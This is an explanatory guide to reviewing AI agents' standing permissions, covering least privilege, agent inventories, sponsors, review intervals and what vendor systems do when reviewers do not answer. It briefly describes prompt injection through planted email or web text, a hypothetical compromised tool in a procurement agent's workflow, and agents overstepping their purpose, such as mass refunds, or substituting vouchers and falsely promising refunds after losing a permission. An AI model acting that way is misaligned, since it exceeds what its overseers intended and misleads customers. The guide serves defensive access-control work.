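# Renewing or Removing an AI Agent's Standing Permissions

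## What a standing permission is and what a review decides

A standing permission stays in force between tasks until someone removes it or it expires. Organisations have long given such permissions to employees and ordinary software. They now give AI agents standing permissions too, such as access to a customer database or the right to issue refunds. In an access review, which is either scheduled or prompted by an event, someone decides whether each permission continues. Access reviews are much older than AI agents, but agents make the decision harder, partly because of how they work.

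### What an agent is

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an AI agent as a large language model that is combined with tools, credentials and an objective, and that chooses its own actions to pursue that objective. A tool here is a program the agent can call, for instance to search a mailbox or write a file. A credential is whatever a system accepts as proof of a permission, such as a password, a key or a token (data, often short-lived, that a system issues as proof).

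*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which a model chooses tools. A surrounding program, the runtime, sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a request to call one of them. The runtime executes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a limit on the number of steps.

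Suppose an online shop runs a support agent, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the returns policy and refunds £30. The agent chose those steps itself, and a different complaint would have led to different steps. The shop had decided beforehand to give the agent access to the order records, the policy documents and the payment system's refund function.

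Parkinson and colleagues distinguish permissions, grants and credentials, which people often conflate. A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading the order records. A grant is the decision that confers one or more permissions. A credential lets the agent use those permissions. One grant may confer twenty permissions when the agent needs two, and a credential may keep working long after everyone has forgotten the grant behind it. The paper therefore defines an agent's effective authority as every operation it can bring about, directly or through a tool that has its own credential. The shop's agent might have no permission on the payment system but still be able to issue refunds through such a tool, and a review of only the agent's account would miss this.

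### Delegated authority and the agent's own

An AI agent gets its permissions either from a user, who delegates some of their own, or from an organisation, which grants them to the agent's own account, called its agent identity. Microsoft, whose Entra service manages accounts for organisations, calls the first delegated access and the second autonomous access.

An agent with delegated authority acts for a user who has signed in. For example, a saleswoman might ask an assistant to find a contract in her mailbox. In the arrangement Microsoft describes, she signs in, and the system exchanges her token for a new one that carries both the agent's identity and the rights she has delegated. The agent can then reach only what she has consented to and is allowed to open herself. An agent with its own authority needs no one to sign in. Microsoft's examples are monitoring network logs and running scheduled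 maintenance, which happen in the background.

A reviewer has to treat the two differently. Delegated access can't exceed the user's own access, but the user's access can change. If the saleswoman transfers to the finance department, her old consent to "read my files" may now cover payroll, even though nobody has changed the agent. When the agent has its own authority, no user's access limits it, so the grant itself has to set the limit. The platform may add some limits. Microsoft, for example, blocks agents from holding certain high-risk permissions, including full control of every user account. The organisation has to decide on the rest, so it needs a sponsor for each agent, a named person who is responsible for the agent's purpose and continued access.

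Some people blur the two routes by handing the agent their own password or running it on a laptop under their own account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns against both habits, because the agent can then impersonate the user and nobody can reliably tell which of them did what. A review would also miss this access, because it looks like the employee's and never appears on a list of what agents hold. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

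### The common forms

Standing permissions come in several technical forms, and four of them cover most of what a reviewer will meet.

One kind of standing permission is a role, a named bundle of permissions, on a service account. A service account is an account for software rather than a person. For example, an agent that writes the weekly sales report might have a "reader" role on the sales database. An agent identity is a newer kind of non-human account made for agents. Microsoft lets organisations give it roles, group memberships and permissions on other programs' interfaces.

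An OAuth grant is another standing permission. OAuth is a standard that lets one program act within another using a token instead of a shared password. An employee makes such a grant when she connects a scheduling agent to her work mail and calendar and clicks "accept" on the consent screen. The consent normally stays on record after the meeting she wanted to arrange is over.

An API key is a cruder credential, a fixed string of characters that a program presents when it calls an outside service. The shop's support agent might use one to look up parcels with a courier. NIST notes that such a key does not prove who is presenting it, so any person or program with a copy can use it, and that it usually gives access to the whole service rather than only the part the agent needs. Keys are also often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

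The last kind of standing permission is the "always allow" rule. Many agent programs ask the user before they run a tool, and offer to remember the answer. A programmer tired of confirming the same test command might tell her coding agent to always allow it. This takes a second and hardly feels like granting access, but the agent now has a standing permission. NIST worries that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. A reflexive click on "always allow" also approves every later request of the same kind, and the rule may sit in a settings file that no central administrator ever opens.

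### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

In computer security, the standard rule for how much access an account should have is the principle of least privilege. NIST's glossary defines *least privilege* as restricting users, and the processes that act for them, to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks".

To apply that definition, someone has to know what the tasks require. This is feasible for an ordinary service account. A nightly backup program runs fixed code, so it reads the same database and writes to the same storage area each time. An administrator can read the code and grant exactly those two permissions. If she grants a third by mistake, the program won't use it unless an attacker takes over the account or a programmer changes the code. The mistake is worth correcting, but it is unlikely to cause harm in the meantime.

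An agent has no such code for the administrator to read. Pirch and colleagues note that even when an agent uses a written "skill", a description of how to do some job, its tool calls can vary with the model, the task and the surrounding text. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment, but offer no answer themselves.

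Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, where programmers keep their code in repositories, using an older and broader type of token. The user asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools on that repository. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. A narrower token would fit this job exactly, but the next job is to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. Any fixed set of permissions that covers all these jobs therefore grants more access than each one needs.

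Moreover, an agent may use its excess permissions, because every permission it holds is an option at every step of its loop. NIST describes agents that work from broad instructions, try several paths to a goal, and use tools or data that nobody expected, which can result in the deletion of a whole dataset. Even without malice, an agent told by a shop manager to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday might refund every one because that is quick, although the person who approved the refund permission meant it for cases like broken kettles.

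Outsiders can exploit the same freedom. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in an email or web page that the model treats as an instruction, which lets the attacker use whatever permissions the agent holds. Parkinson and colleagues stress that the danger can come from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a channel to the outside world, even if each may be harmless alone. A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time can therefore approve a set that nobody would have accepted as a whole.

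Agents raise some of the same problems as employees, who also choose their own actions and misuse access in ways nobody foresaw. Organisations manage employees with ordinary permissions, and NIST presents most of the problems with agents as old ones for which existing standards are the right place to start. But agents can work at a speed and scale far beyond a person's, so an unforeseen use may be complete before anyone notices it. Knowing that someone may check also helps restrain employees. Parkinson and colleagues observe that an agent has no fear of audit, and conclude that something outside the agent has to enforce limits on it. Permissions are limits of that kind, which is a reason to take some care over which of them continue.

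### The four outcomes

A review of a permission can end in four ways. In the table, the shop's agent is currently allowed to refund up to £200 on any order.

| Outcome | What remains in force | The refund permission afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The same permission, until a stated date | Up to £200 on any order, for six more months |
| Narrow | A permission with fewer actions, fewer resources or lower limits | Up to £50, on domestic orders only |
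| Replace with on-demand access | Nothing between tasks | The agent gets access for one complaint and loses it when the case closes |
| Remove | Nothing | Staff issue refunds, and the agent only drafts the request |

Renewal here means a recorded decision to keep a permission until a set end date. Narrowing a permission is also renewal, of a smaller permission. A permission that stays in place only because nobody reviewed it has the same immediate effect, but it hasn't been renewed, since no one has judged whether to keep it. What the system should do with a permission when nobody answers is a separate choice, called the default outcome.

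On-demand access is an established idea for human administrators, usually called just-in-time access. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre describes it as giving users privileged access only for a specific timeframe. Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which an AI agent asks for extra authority within bounds its owner has set and holds it on a lease. When the lease runs out, the agent falls back to a small baseline. They say that how well this would work in practice is an open research question, though simpler forms of task-by-task access already exist.

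All four outcomes apply to the permission, not the agent itself. The shop can remove its agent's permission to issue refunds, and the agent will still answer questions about delivery times. Microsoft's system also separates the two decisions. When a time-limited package of access expires, the agent identity loses access to those resources but remains in the directory, and disabling the agent is a separate action that its sponsor can take. Merging the two decisions makes the review needlessly hard, because reviewers will nearly always renew a permission if the only alternative is switching off a useful agent.

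### Two questions

Under NIST's catalogue of security controls, renewal depends on whether a privilege is still needed. The relevant control, which Aerospace Corporation's *AC-6(7)* reproduces, directs an organisation to review privileges at a frequency it chooses "to validate the need for such privileges", and to reassign or remove them where necessary. STIGViewer's *Review of User Privileges* reproduces the accompanying discussion, which explains that needs shift as an organisation's work, technology and threats change, so someone must check periodically whether the original reason still holds.

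For fixed code, it is mostly enough to check whether the permission is still needed, because a program that behaved properly last year and has not changed will probably do so again. For an agent, the reviewer also needs to ask whether it can still be trusted with the permission. The shop may need refunds as much as ever, but it may also have moved the agent to a new model, rewritten its instructions or connected it to a public inbox where strangers can send it text. The system using the account has then changed, even though the account's name and the reason for the grant are the same. The catalogue's mention of technology and threats could perhaps be read to cover this question, but it is safer to ask it separately, since a reviewer who has just confirmed a need will easily feel that the work is done.

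The reviewer has to judge separately whether the work still needs the permission and whether the agent is reliable enough to hold it. If the work no longer needs the permission, the reviewer should remove it, even if the agent has a spotless record. The decision is harder when the work does need the permission but the agent's reliability is in doubt. The need is then a reason to find another way of getting the work done, perhaps with a lower limit or with a person issuing the refunds, but it is not evidence that the agent is reliable. The two questions often have to be answered by different people. Whoever runs the support desk knows whether refunds still go through the agent, but may not know that the model behind it changed in March.

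## Preparing the review: the list, the responsible person and the date

A reviewer can only decide about permissions that somebody has listed, so preparation starts with an inventory of the agents and their access. Each entry needs a purpose, a sponsor and a date.

### Listing the agents and what they can reach

The organisation's account directory is the natural place to start the list of agents, but it misses those that run under employees' own accounts. New agents can also appear without an administrator's involvement. Microsoft Entra creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint, and Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that one setting lets any user in the organisation create a blueprint.

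The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a trusted registry of agents. The organisation periodically compares the registry with the agents that are running, and denies access to any agent or key missing from it. Sign-in logs help with the comparison, and Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes filters for finding agents' sign-ins. Denying access also helps complete the list, because whoever depends on an unlisted agent will soon ask why it has stopped. An organisation that has never kept a registry should probably log unlisted agents for a few weeks before denying them access, or it may cut off work that people rely on.

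Each entry should cover everything the agent can reach, including through tools that have their own credentials and through permissions it inherits or shares. According to Microsoft, an agent identity can inherit delegated permissions from its blueprint, so ten agents may hold a permission that nobody granted to any of them individually. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, the agents in a project share one identity until somebody publishes them. If the shop builds its support agent in the same project as an agent that drafts newsletters, the newsletter agent can use every permission the shop has granted to the shared identity, including permission to issue refunds. A reviewer can't remove that permission from one agent without removing it from the other.

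An API key that several agents share creates the same difficulty. NIST's account-management control AC-2, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, calls for a process for changing shared credentials when someone leaves the group that uses them. The organisation can't do that without knowing who shares each key, so the list should record it.

### Recording what each permission is for

The purpose should be specific enough that a reviewer can tell when it no longer applies. For example, if the purpose is "Refund damaged or missing goods without waiting for staff" and the shop hands those complaints to a courier's claims service, a reviewer can find that out with one phone call. "Customer support" is too broad because it applies for as long as the shop has customers.

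The purpose is easiest to record when someone requests the access. In Ping Identity's account-management service, the person requesting access for an agent enters a justification and a duration, according to *Advanced Identity Cloud Agent Governance*. For older permissions, someone has to ask whoever granted them. If nobody remembers the reason, the entry should read "unknown", because a plausible guess would be mistaken for the real reason at the next review.

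A finished entry for the shop might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Support agent |
| Permission | Refund up to £200 on any order |
| How the agent holds it | Through a payment tool with its own API key, which the returns agent also uses |
| Purpose | Refund damaged or missing goods without waiting for staff |
| Sponsor | Priya Shah, head of customer support |
| Next review | 1 April 2027 |

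### Permissions that are dangerous together

Approving permissions one at a time can let through a dangerous combination, whether a single agent holds it or it is spread over several. Suppose the shop's support agent can't pay refunds above £200, but can mark a larger one as approved in a queue. A second agent, in accounts, pays any refund marked as approved there. Each permission looks reasonable to someone reviewing only that agent, because the support agent can't pay out large sums and the accounts agent pays only approved refunds. Together, though, the permissions let a stranger with a persuasive complaint collect £2,000 without any person having looked at it.

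Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that ordinary reviews miss the authority that arises when the permissions of connected agents combine. An agent with no access to something sensitive may still be able to approve another agent's access to it, and an agent's reach depends partly on what other agents do with its output. He proposes examining this combined authority alongside the usual check of each permission.

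His method first finds pairs of agents that meet, either because one can write to something the other reads or because they can message each other. It then measures how far apart in the organisation their permissions lie. Each resource has a place in a tree of departments, and the distance between two different resources is

$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both resources, with the whole organisation at depth 0, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that depends on the more sensitive resource. Pairs that span the organisation score higher than pairs within one team. If a meeting pair's highest relevant score reaches the organisation's chosen threshold, the method treats the first agent as able to influence the second.

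In Parisel's invented company, one agent can write to wire transfers and to a queue of signing authorisations, both in finance. Another agent reads that queue and a software release manifest in engineering. Finance and engineering belong to the same division, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between the wire transfers and the manifest is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, which is exactly the company's threshold. An entry in the queue can also authorise access to the manifest, so the method flags the pair. Each agent is well below the company's limit of 0.5 for a single agent, so a reviewer who checked only that limit would pass both.

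The method also flags the reverse arrangement, in which the agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it. In the shop, for example, an agent might request refunds and also write the case notes that the approving agent relies on.

The scores depend on thresholds and sensitivity labels that somebody has to choose, and the paper applies the scores only to this invented company. A flag means that two permissions could in theory be combined, but it doesn't show that any working process combines them. The distance measure also ignores the difference between reading a record and deleting it. The method is therefore better for deciding which permissions to examine than for deciding which to remove. With 50 agents holding 20 permissions each, it may need up to 980,000 comparisons, which a computer can do easily but are too many for a person to do by hand.

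A small organisation can still do a rough version by hand. For each approval permission, the list should show which agent or system acts on the approval, and for each place where an agent can write, which other agents read from it. Parisel requires explicit authorisation for every link through which one agent can influence another, so each link can have its own entry, with a purpose and a responsible person.

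### Sponsor, owner and manager

Microsoft distinguishes between an agent's sponsor, owner and manager. The sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and access. The owner is a technical administrator who manages its settings and credentials. The manager is the person the agent reports to in the organisation chart. Some agents also have a separate user account for services built for people. The manager can request access for that account but can't change or delete the agent.

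Only a sponsor is required when someone creates an agent identity. The shop should name an owner too, because the sponsor may not hear about technical changes. Sponsors also can't re-enable an agent after disabling it, according to a September 2026 correction to Microsoft's documentation recorded in Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). If a sponsor disables the wrong agent and it has no owner, the shop has to find an administrator to turn it back on.

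If a signed-in user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Microsoft usually makes that user the sponsor by default. This could be a developer who built the agent for the support team and has no authority over refunds. Microsoft also accepts certain groups as sponsors, which helps when someone is on holiday, but each member may assume that another will do the review. One named person should be responsible for the review, with the group as a backup. Reviewers who don't know enough to decide need a way to pass the review on. Ping Identity lets them forward it to a colleague with more context.

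### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft says that if a sponsor leaves the organisation, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. The organisation therefore always has a current employee to ask. This prevents a common problem with old accounts, where the only person responsible has left and review requests go to a mailbox nobody reads.

But that employee may know nothing about the agent, not even that they are now its sponsor. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the new sponsor is not notified of the transfer unless the organisation sets up workflows to do so. The agent keeps all its permissions. A manager whose team built many agents could become the sponsor of a dozen in one afternoon and first learn of it from a review request about an unfamiliar database.

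An organisation may also want to test whether the transfer happens. Microsoft's guide to these workflows lists "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" as a task that an administrator selects, which seems to conflict with the claim that the transfer is automatic. As Microsoft describes it, the automatic transfer also covers only people who leave the organisation, so a sponsor who moves from customer support to marketing may remain responsible for refunds unless a workflow or a colleague changes the record.

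The best remedy is for the outgoing sponsor to go through the list with their successor before leaving, explain what each item is for and point out anything they had meant to remove. If that is impossible, the new sponsor should review the agent within a few weeks of the transfer. A renewal from someone who has only just taken over the agent is worth little, even if the system accepts it.

### What official rules require

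The main official rules leave most of the timetable to the organisation. AC-2 requires it to review accounts at a frequency it defines, and lists service accounts as one type of account. AC-6(7), the NIST control on reviewing privileges, also leaves the frequency blank, and Aerospace Corporation's copy of the text has a second blank for the "roles or classes of users" whose privileges will be reviewed. An organisation that wrote "employees and administrators" there could comply without ever reviewing an agent, so it should name agents explicitly. STIGViewer lists AC-6(7) in NIST's moderate and high baselines, the sets of controls for systems whose failure would do more than limited harm. Neither AC-6(7) nor AC-2's instruction to review accounts mentions a sign-off.

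Businesses that handle payment cards also have to consider PCI DSS 4, the card industry's security standard, and financial firms licensed in New York have to consider section 500.7 of the state's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500. myctrl.tools' *IAC-17—Periodic Review of Account Privileges*, an entry in a catalogue of security controls, links the periodic review of people's and service accounts' privileges to the New York regulation. That cross-reference does not establish how often a firm must review privileges or who must sign. A firm under either set of rules should take both points from the current text and treat them as a minimum.

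None of these was written for AI agents. The joint guidance of May 2026 was, but it sets no review interval either. It recommends logging changes to identities and privileges and auditing them regularly, but has no rule on who signs off a review. NIST's work on agent identity was at the concept stage in February 2026, when Booth and colleagues invited comments until 2 April to help decide the project's scope. They planned to publish a practice guide eventually, but did not ask how often an agent's access should be reviewed.

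### Setting the interval

The most detailed instructions for agents come from a vendor, Amazon's cloud business AWS. Its *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* combines automated analysis with reviews by people. Software can scan every agent's permissions daily and compare them with activity logs, but the scan won't show that an unused permission is for a project starting next month, or that the agent's job has changed. Reviewers can find that out, but they can't inspect hundreds of roles every day. AWS therefore recommends going through the automated findings weekly, most severe first, and holding a formal review at intervals that depend on the agent's risk. It tells organisations to record the findings, the action taken and a sign-off for each cycle.

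AWS also names five practices to avoid. The first is reviewing permissions only once a year or after an incident, which lets excess access build up for months. The second is reviewing every agent equally often, which gives an agent that can change live data no more attention than one that answers questions. The other three are trying to do everything by hand, treating the software's findings as information without fixing anything, and having no alert for permission changes, so that an unauthorised change is discovered only at the next scheduled review.

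AWS gives no intervals for the formal review. The following schedule is only an illustration:

| What the agent can do | Formal review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approve other accounts' access, change live data in bulk, or move money without a low limit | Every three months | A single error may be impossible to undo, so a mistaken grant should not last long |
| Read personal data, or act within a limit that the system enforces | Every six months | The limit contains the harm from each action, and a longer period gives the reviewer more activity to judge |
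| Only read public or ordinary internal material | Every year | The main danger is that its access grows, and alerts on permission changes should catch that |

The shop's support agent belongs in the middle row if the payment system itself blocks refunds above £200. AWS would be stricter and class the agent as high-risk because its tools can change data. The shop might agree once it considers that a limit on each order does not limit the total, so a thousand refunds of £190 could still cost it £190,000. The yearly interval is defensible only if the weekly checks and alerts are also running.

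An agent's most dangerous permission, or combination of permissions, should determine its row. The reviewer should check all its permissions on the same date, because someone who sees the approval permission in March and the payment permission in June may never notice that the agent has both.

The review date should be in the access system where possible, because people ignore spreadsheets. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions assigned directly, outside its time-limited packages, have no expiry date. In May, Microsoft staff told customers that regular reviews of the agents themselves still took manual effort (Microsoft, 2026). Entra Diff lists newer policies, still in preview, that can require someone to reconfirm an agent periodically and can set a minimum number of sponsors.

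### Events that bring the date forward

Some changes call for a review before the scheduled date. After a change of model or a rewrite of the prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the agent's past behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do. A new tool extends what the agent can reach and may be dangerous in combination with a permission it already has. If the agent's purpose changes, the reason on the list no longer supports the permission, even if the agent uses it every day. When a sponsor leaves, the successor has to decide whether to answer for the agent's access.

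Changes around the agent can also be a reason to review its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation checks only at deployment. Other agents gradually start relying on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The organisation might have caught the problem while it was still small if it had reviewed the permissions when the first of those other agents connected.

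Someone has to notice these events. Alerts can report a new permission within minutes, and AC-2 calls for organisations to align account management with their procedures for people who leave or transfer. But editing a prompt doesn't change any permissions, so access alerts won't report it. The owner should have to tell the sponsor before a new model or prompt goes live, for instance on the release approval form.

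After an incident, the organisation may need to restrict an agent's access before it has time for a review. The joint guidance recommends rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and the organisation can then decide at the review what to restore. It also gives priority to reviewing high-risk cases in which a safeguard or a human reviewer stopped the agent. If the shop's agent tries to refund £2,000 and the payment system blocks the refund, the shop loses no money, but the sponsor should hear about it that week.

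## What happens when nobody answers

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the shop's access system sends Priya Shah a request to renew or remove the support agent's refund permission. Her answer is due by 1 April, but she never opens the message. The system must then either keep or remove the permission by default. Whoever set up the review has already chosen that default, perhaps by leaving a menu setting unchanged. The choice applies to every permission whose review goes unanswered, and that person made it without looking at any of them. Someone accountable for the result, such as the head of the department whose work might stop, should agree to the default before it is set.

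### Microsoft Entra's settings

In Microsoft Entra's access reviews, the "If reviewers don't respond" setting determines the default outcome. Its four options are to leave the access unchanged, remove it, approve it, or follow the system's recommendation.

If nobody answers, "No change" and "Approve access" both leave the account's access as it was, but with "Approve access", an auditor who later counts approvals may include some that nobody gave. An organisation that wants to preserve access when reviewers don't respond should probably choose "No change", because it doesn't look like a decision.

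Taking the system's recommendation when nobody answers suits employees better than agents. According to Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks*, the system can recommend removal when someone hasn't signed in for 30 days, or when their access differs from that of others in the same reporting structure. An agent that signs in every night to fetch order records looks active even if it hasn't issued a refund since Christmas, and it may have no comparable peers.

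A reviewer can also reply without deciding. Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* explains that if she selects "Don't know", the account keeps its access and the system logs her choice. An organization that removes access when nobody replies would therefore treat "Don't know" more leniently than no reply, and a sponsor could easily use it to keep a permission without vouching for it. To address this, an administrator can set up a multi-stage review that passes both unanswered and "Don't know" items to a second reviewer. Of the four sample configurations Microsoft gives for such reviews, three remove access if nobody responds. The fourth approves access, but only after the application's owner and then the user's manager have had a chance to decide.

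If the administrator has switched off "Auto apply results to resource", choosing removal for unanswered reviews has no effect until somebody applies the results. This kind of review also may not include agents, because Microsoft describes its widest scope as "all user objects" associated with a group or application, and an agent identity is a different kind of account. Before relying on the setting, an administrator should put an agent in a test group and see whether it appears on the reviewer's list.

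### Access that runs out by itself

With Entra's time-limited access packages, the administrator sets how long an agent's access lasts. As the end date approaches, Microsoft notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension if the policy permits one. The request can trigger a new round of approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the assignment expires and the agent loses access to the package's resources, with no review needed.

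This is the safer arrangement for most permissions, but it has gaps. Microsoft promises the warning only where the agent has a sponsor on record. Access packages for agents can contain group memberships, directory roles and API permissions, but not application roles, SAP roles or SharePoint Online site roles. An organisation whose agents work mainly in SAP could truthfully say that it uses expiring access while most of its agents' permissions have no end date. The sponsor also has to request an extension early. If she asks the day before the deadline and the approver is away, the permission may expire even though she wanted to keep it.

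Microsoft's newer lifecycle policies apply to the agent itself and can require periodic reconfirmation. Entra Diff also lists notifications, grace periods and enforcement actions among their features. These suggest that an unanswered reconfirmation eventually has consequences, but the policies are still in preview, so it would be safer to test this on an unimportant agent before relying on it. In March 2026, Microsoft staff were more explicit about a related tool, describing rules that can detect an agent nobody has used for a set period, notify its owner, and disable or delete the agent if the owner takes no action. Such a rule is useful for abandoned agents but unsuitable for removing a single doubtful permission, because it also stops everything else the agent does.

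### Okta and SailPoint

Okta, which also sells account-management services, calls an access review a campaign and offers campaigns for AI agents as an early-access feature. When an administrator selects an agent, the campaign covers all of its connections to other systems, according to Okta's *Create identity campaigns to certify resource connections*. The agent's owner can be the reviewer. If the agent has no owner on record or the owner's account is deactivated, the review goes to a fallback reviewer, according to Okta's *Create resource campaigns to certify apps with AI agents*.

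These campaigns use Okta's ordinary settings for what happens after a review. If a reviewer doesn't respond, Okta can either take no action or remove the account from the resource, according to its *About remediation*. The administrator's choice between these options determines what happens to an agent's connection.

Adding a second reviewer in Okta doesn't help when the first never answers, though it can in Entra. Okta's *Understand remediation* explains that an item reaches the second reviewer only after the first has approved or revoked it. If Priya never answers, her manager never sees the request, and the setting for unanswered reviews takes effect when the campaign ends.

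A second reviewer can reverse a decision by not responding to it. Suppose Priya revokes the refund permission, the campaign sends revocations as well as approvals to the finance director, and he doesn't reply. The campaign's no-response setting then applies to his stage. If that setting is to take no action, the agent keeps the permission, even though Priya, the only person who reviewed it, chose to revoke it.

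A campaign may also never start. Okta won't launch it on the scheduled date if one of the selected agents has no active connection, so a single idle agent could prevent the review of all the others. No response would be overdue, because no requests would have been sent. Someone should check on the scheduled day that the requests went out.

At SailPoint, a third vendor, passing a review's deadline may not remove any access. In a thread on its developer forum, *Certification campaign remains active after end date with automatic revocation configured*, a customer's review had stayed open past its end date without removing anything. According to the reply, the end date was only a due date for reviewers. Under this customer's setting, an administrator still had to complete the campaign and choose whether to keep or revoke the undecided items.

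Products change, and settings interact in ways that are hard to predict from the documentation. The most reliable way to learn what a system does when nobody answers is to put a harmless permission under review, ignore the request, and check after the deadline whether the permission still works.

### Why silence should normally end access

The oldest argument for removal by default comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse access unless something specifically permits it. If the system refuses access by mistake, the person who needed it complains and somebody corrects the error, whereas access allowed by mistake may go unnoticed for years because everyone can carry on working.

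This argument applies well to unanswered reviews. If the shop wrongly removes the refund permission, complaints about broken kettles pile up and Priya hears about it by lunchtime. But nobody has a reason to contact her if the shop wrongly keeps the permission.

Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989) gives a second reason, from the design of shared file systems. A server lets other computers keep copies of a file, and to stop those copies going out of date, it needs approval from every computer holding one before it changes the file. If one of those computers crashes, it can't approve the change, and the server might wait forever. Gray and Cheriton therefore had the server require a computer's approval only while that computer holds a lease, which runs out unless the computer renews it. If a computer stops responding, the server can change the file once the lease ends, without finding out what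 went wrong.

An access system is in a similar position when a sponsor doesn't answer. She may be ill, busy, or no longer at the company, and an expiry date handles each case without an investigation. The comparison is weaker for renewal. Gray and Cheriton found that leases of around ten seconds worked well, because a computer can renew every few seconds with little overhead. A sponsor can't, so her leases have to last for months, and an unneeded permission may remain active for most of that time. Automatic renewal would save her the trouble, but it would no longer show that anyone still wanted the permission.

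People also tend to prefer whatever is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked participants to imagine inheriting money. Some inherited cash and chose between shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a riskier one, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Others read that much of the money was already in one of these, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. More people chose an investment when the money was already in it than when they inherited cash.

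The experiment suggests that sponsors who answer will lean towards keeping what an agent already has. It didn't test what happens when sponsors don't answer, because all the participants did. A system that also keeps permissions when nobody answers would add to this bias. The bias may also affect the administrator, because selecting "No change" can feel like not making a choice.

### What removal can break

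One objection to removal by default is that it stops work somebody needed. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument depends on people noticing a wrongful refusal quickly, as they would with the refund permission. But suppose the shop's accounts agent has a permission it uses once a year, to file a tax return. If the system removes it in April because a sponsor was on holiday, nobody will notice until the return is due in January. By then, the person who remembers how to restore the permission may have left.

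A backup program that loses its permission stops with an error message, but an agent may try another way to reach its goal. The support agent might start sending gift vouchers instead of refunds, or tell customers that a refund is coming when it can't pay one. The lost permission is then harder to notice, and the substitute may be worse than the original action. Before the permission ends, the owner should change the agent's instructions so that it passes refund requests to staff.

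Sponsors may also adapt to removal by default. After losing a useful permission once or twice, a sponsor may start rubber-stamping every extension as soon as the warning arrives. The renewals would then involve no more thought than ignoring the requests did. In one respect this would be worse, since an unanswered request at least shows that nobody looked. But an extension does leave a named person responsible, and it gives the organisation something to check. The organisation can also reduce the temptation by making mistaken removals quick to reverse. If Priya can get the refund permission back within an hour, she has less reason to extend it just in case.

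In Entra, an agent identity can request an access package, and Microsoft sends the request to the usual approvers. An agent whose access lapsed by mistake could request it again the same day. The approvers would still need to ask why the sponsor let it lapse, because the request is evidence only that the agent tried to do something.

### 120 unanswered permissions

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. An organisation reviews 400 permissions and gets no answer for 120 of them, of which 72 (60%) are no longer needed and 48 still are. Keeping all 120 leaves the 72 unneeded permissions in force, while removing them all cuts off the 48 that somebody was relying on.

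Counting errors favours removal, by 48 to 72, but the two kinds of error don't cost the same. Let H be the expected harm from leaving one unneeded permission in place until the next review, and C the cost of wrongly removing one that is needed. Removal is better when

$$72H > 48C$$

that is, when H is more than two-thirds of C. For a permission to move money, H is probably large, and if someone can restore access in an hour, C is small. For read-only access to the shop's delivery schedule, H may be close to zero.

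The result also depends heavily on the 60%. If only 20% of the unanswered permissions were unneeded, 24 would be unneeded and 96 needed, and H would have to be more than four times C. Few organisations know their figure, but they could estimate it by picking 20 unanswered permissions at random and phoning people until they learn whether anyone still needs each one.

These figures cover a single review. The results over several reviews depend on why people didn't answer. Suppose each request independently has a 30% chance of going unanswered, and sponsors who do answer remove the permissions they don't need. Of the 72 unneeded permissions that survived the first review, about 22 would survive the second and about 6 the third. Keeping permissions by default would then do limited damage, because each review would catch most of what the last one missed.

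The people who don't answer are more likely to be the same ones each time, such as a sponsor who has left or one who filters review requests into a folder. In that case, the 72 unneeded permissions grow in number as some of the 48 needed ones stop being needed. If a quarter of those still needed fall out of use between one review and the next, the number of unneeded permissions rises from 72 to 84, then 93, then about 100. By the fourth quarterly review, nine months after the first, more than 80% of the unanswered permissions are unneeded. If permissions are removed by default instead, each request to restore a needed one also identifies a person who can answer for it next time.

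### What neglected access has cost

H is hard to estimate, but Microsoft's experience shows that it can be large. In January 2024 the company disclosed that a Russian state-backed group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, had guessed the password of an old test account. The group found an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to get into employees' email, including senior leaders'. No AI agent was involved, but an abandoned agent could have the same kind of standing permission.

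A review would probably have caught this one. A reviewer would have struggled to explain why a test application needed access to corporate systems, and if nobody had answered, removal by default would have ended the access. But the application would have had to be on the list, and inventories tend to miss old test systems. A review also wouldn't have fixed the weak password.

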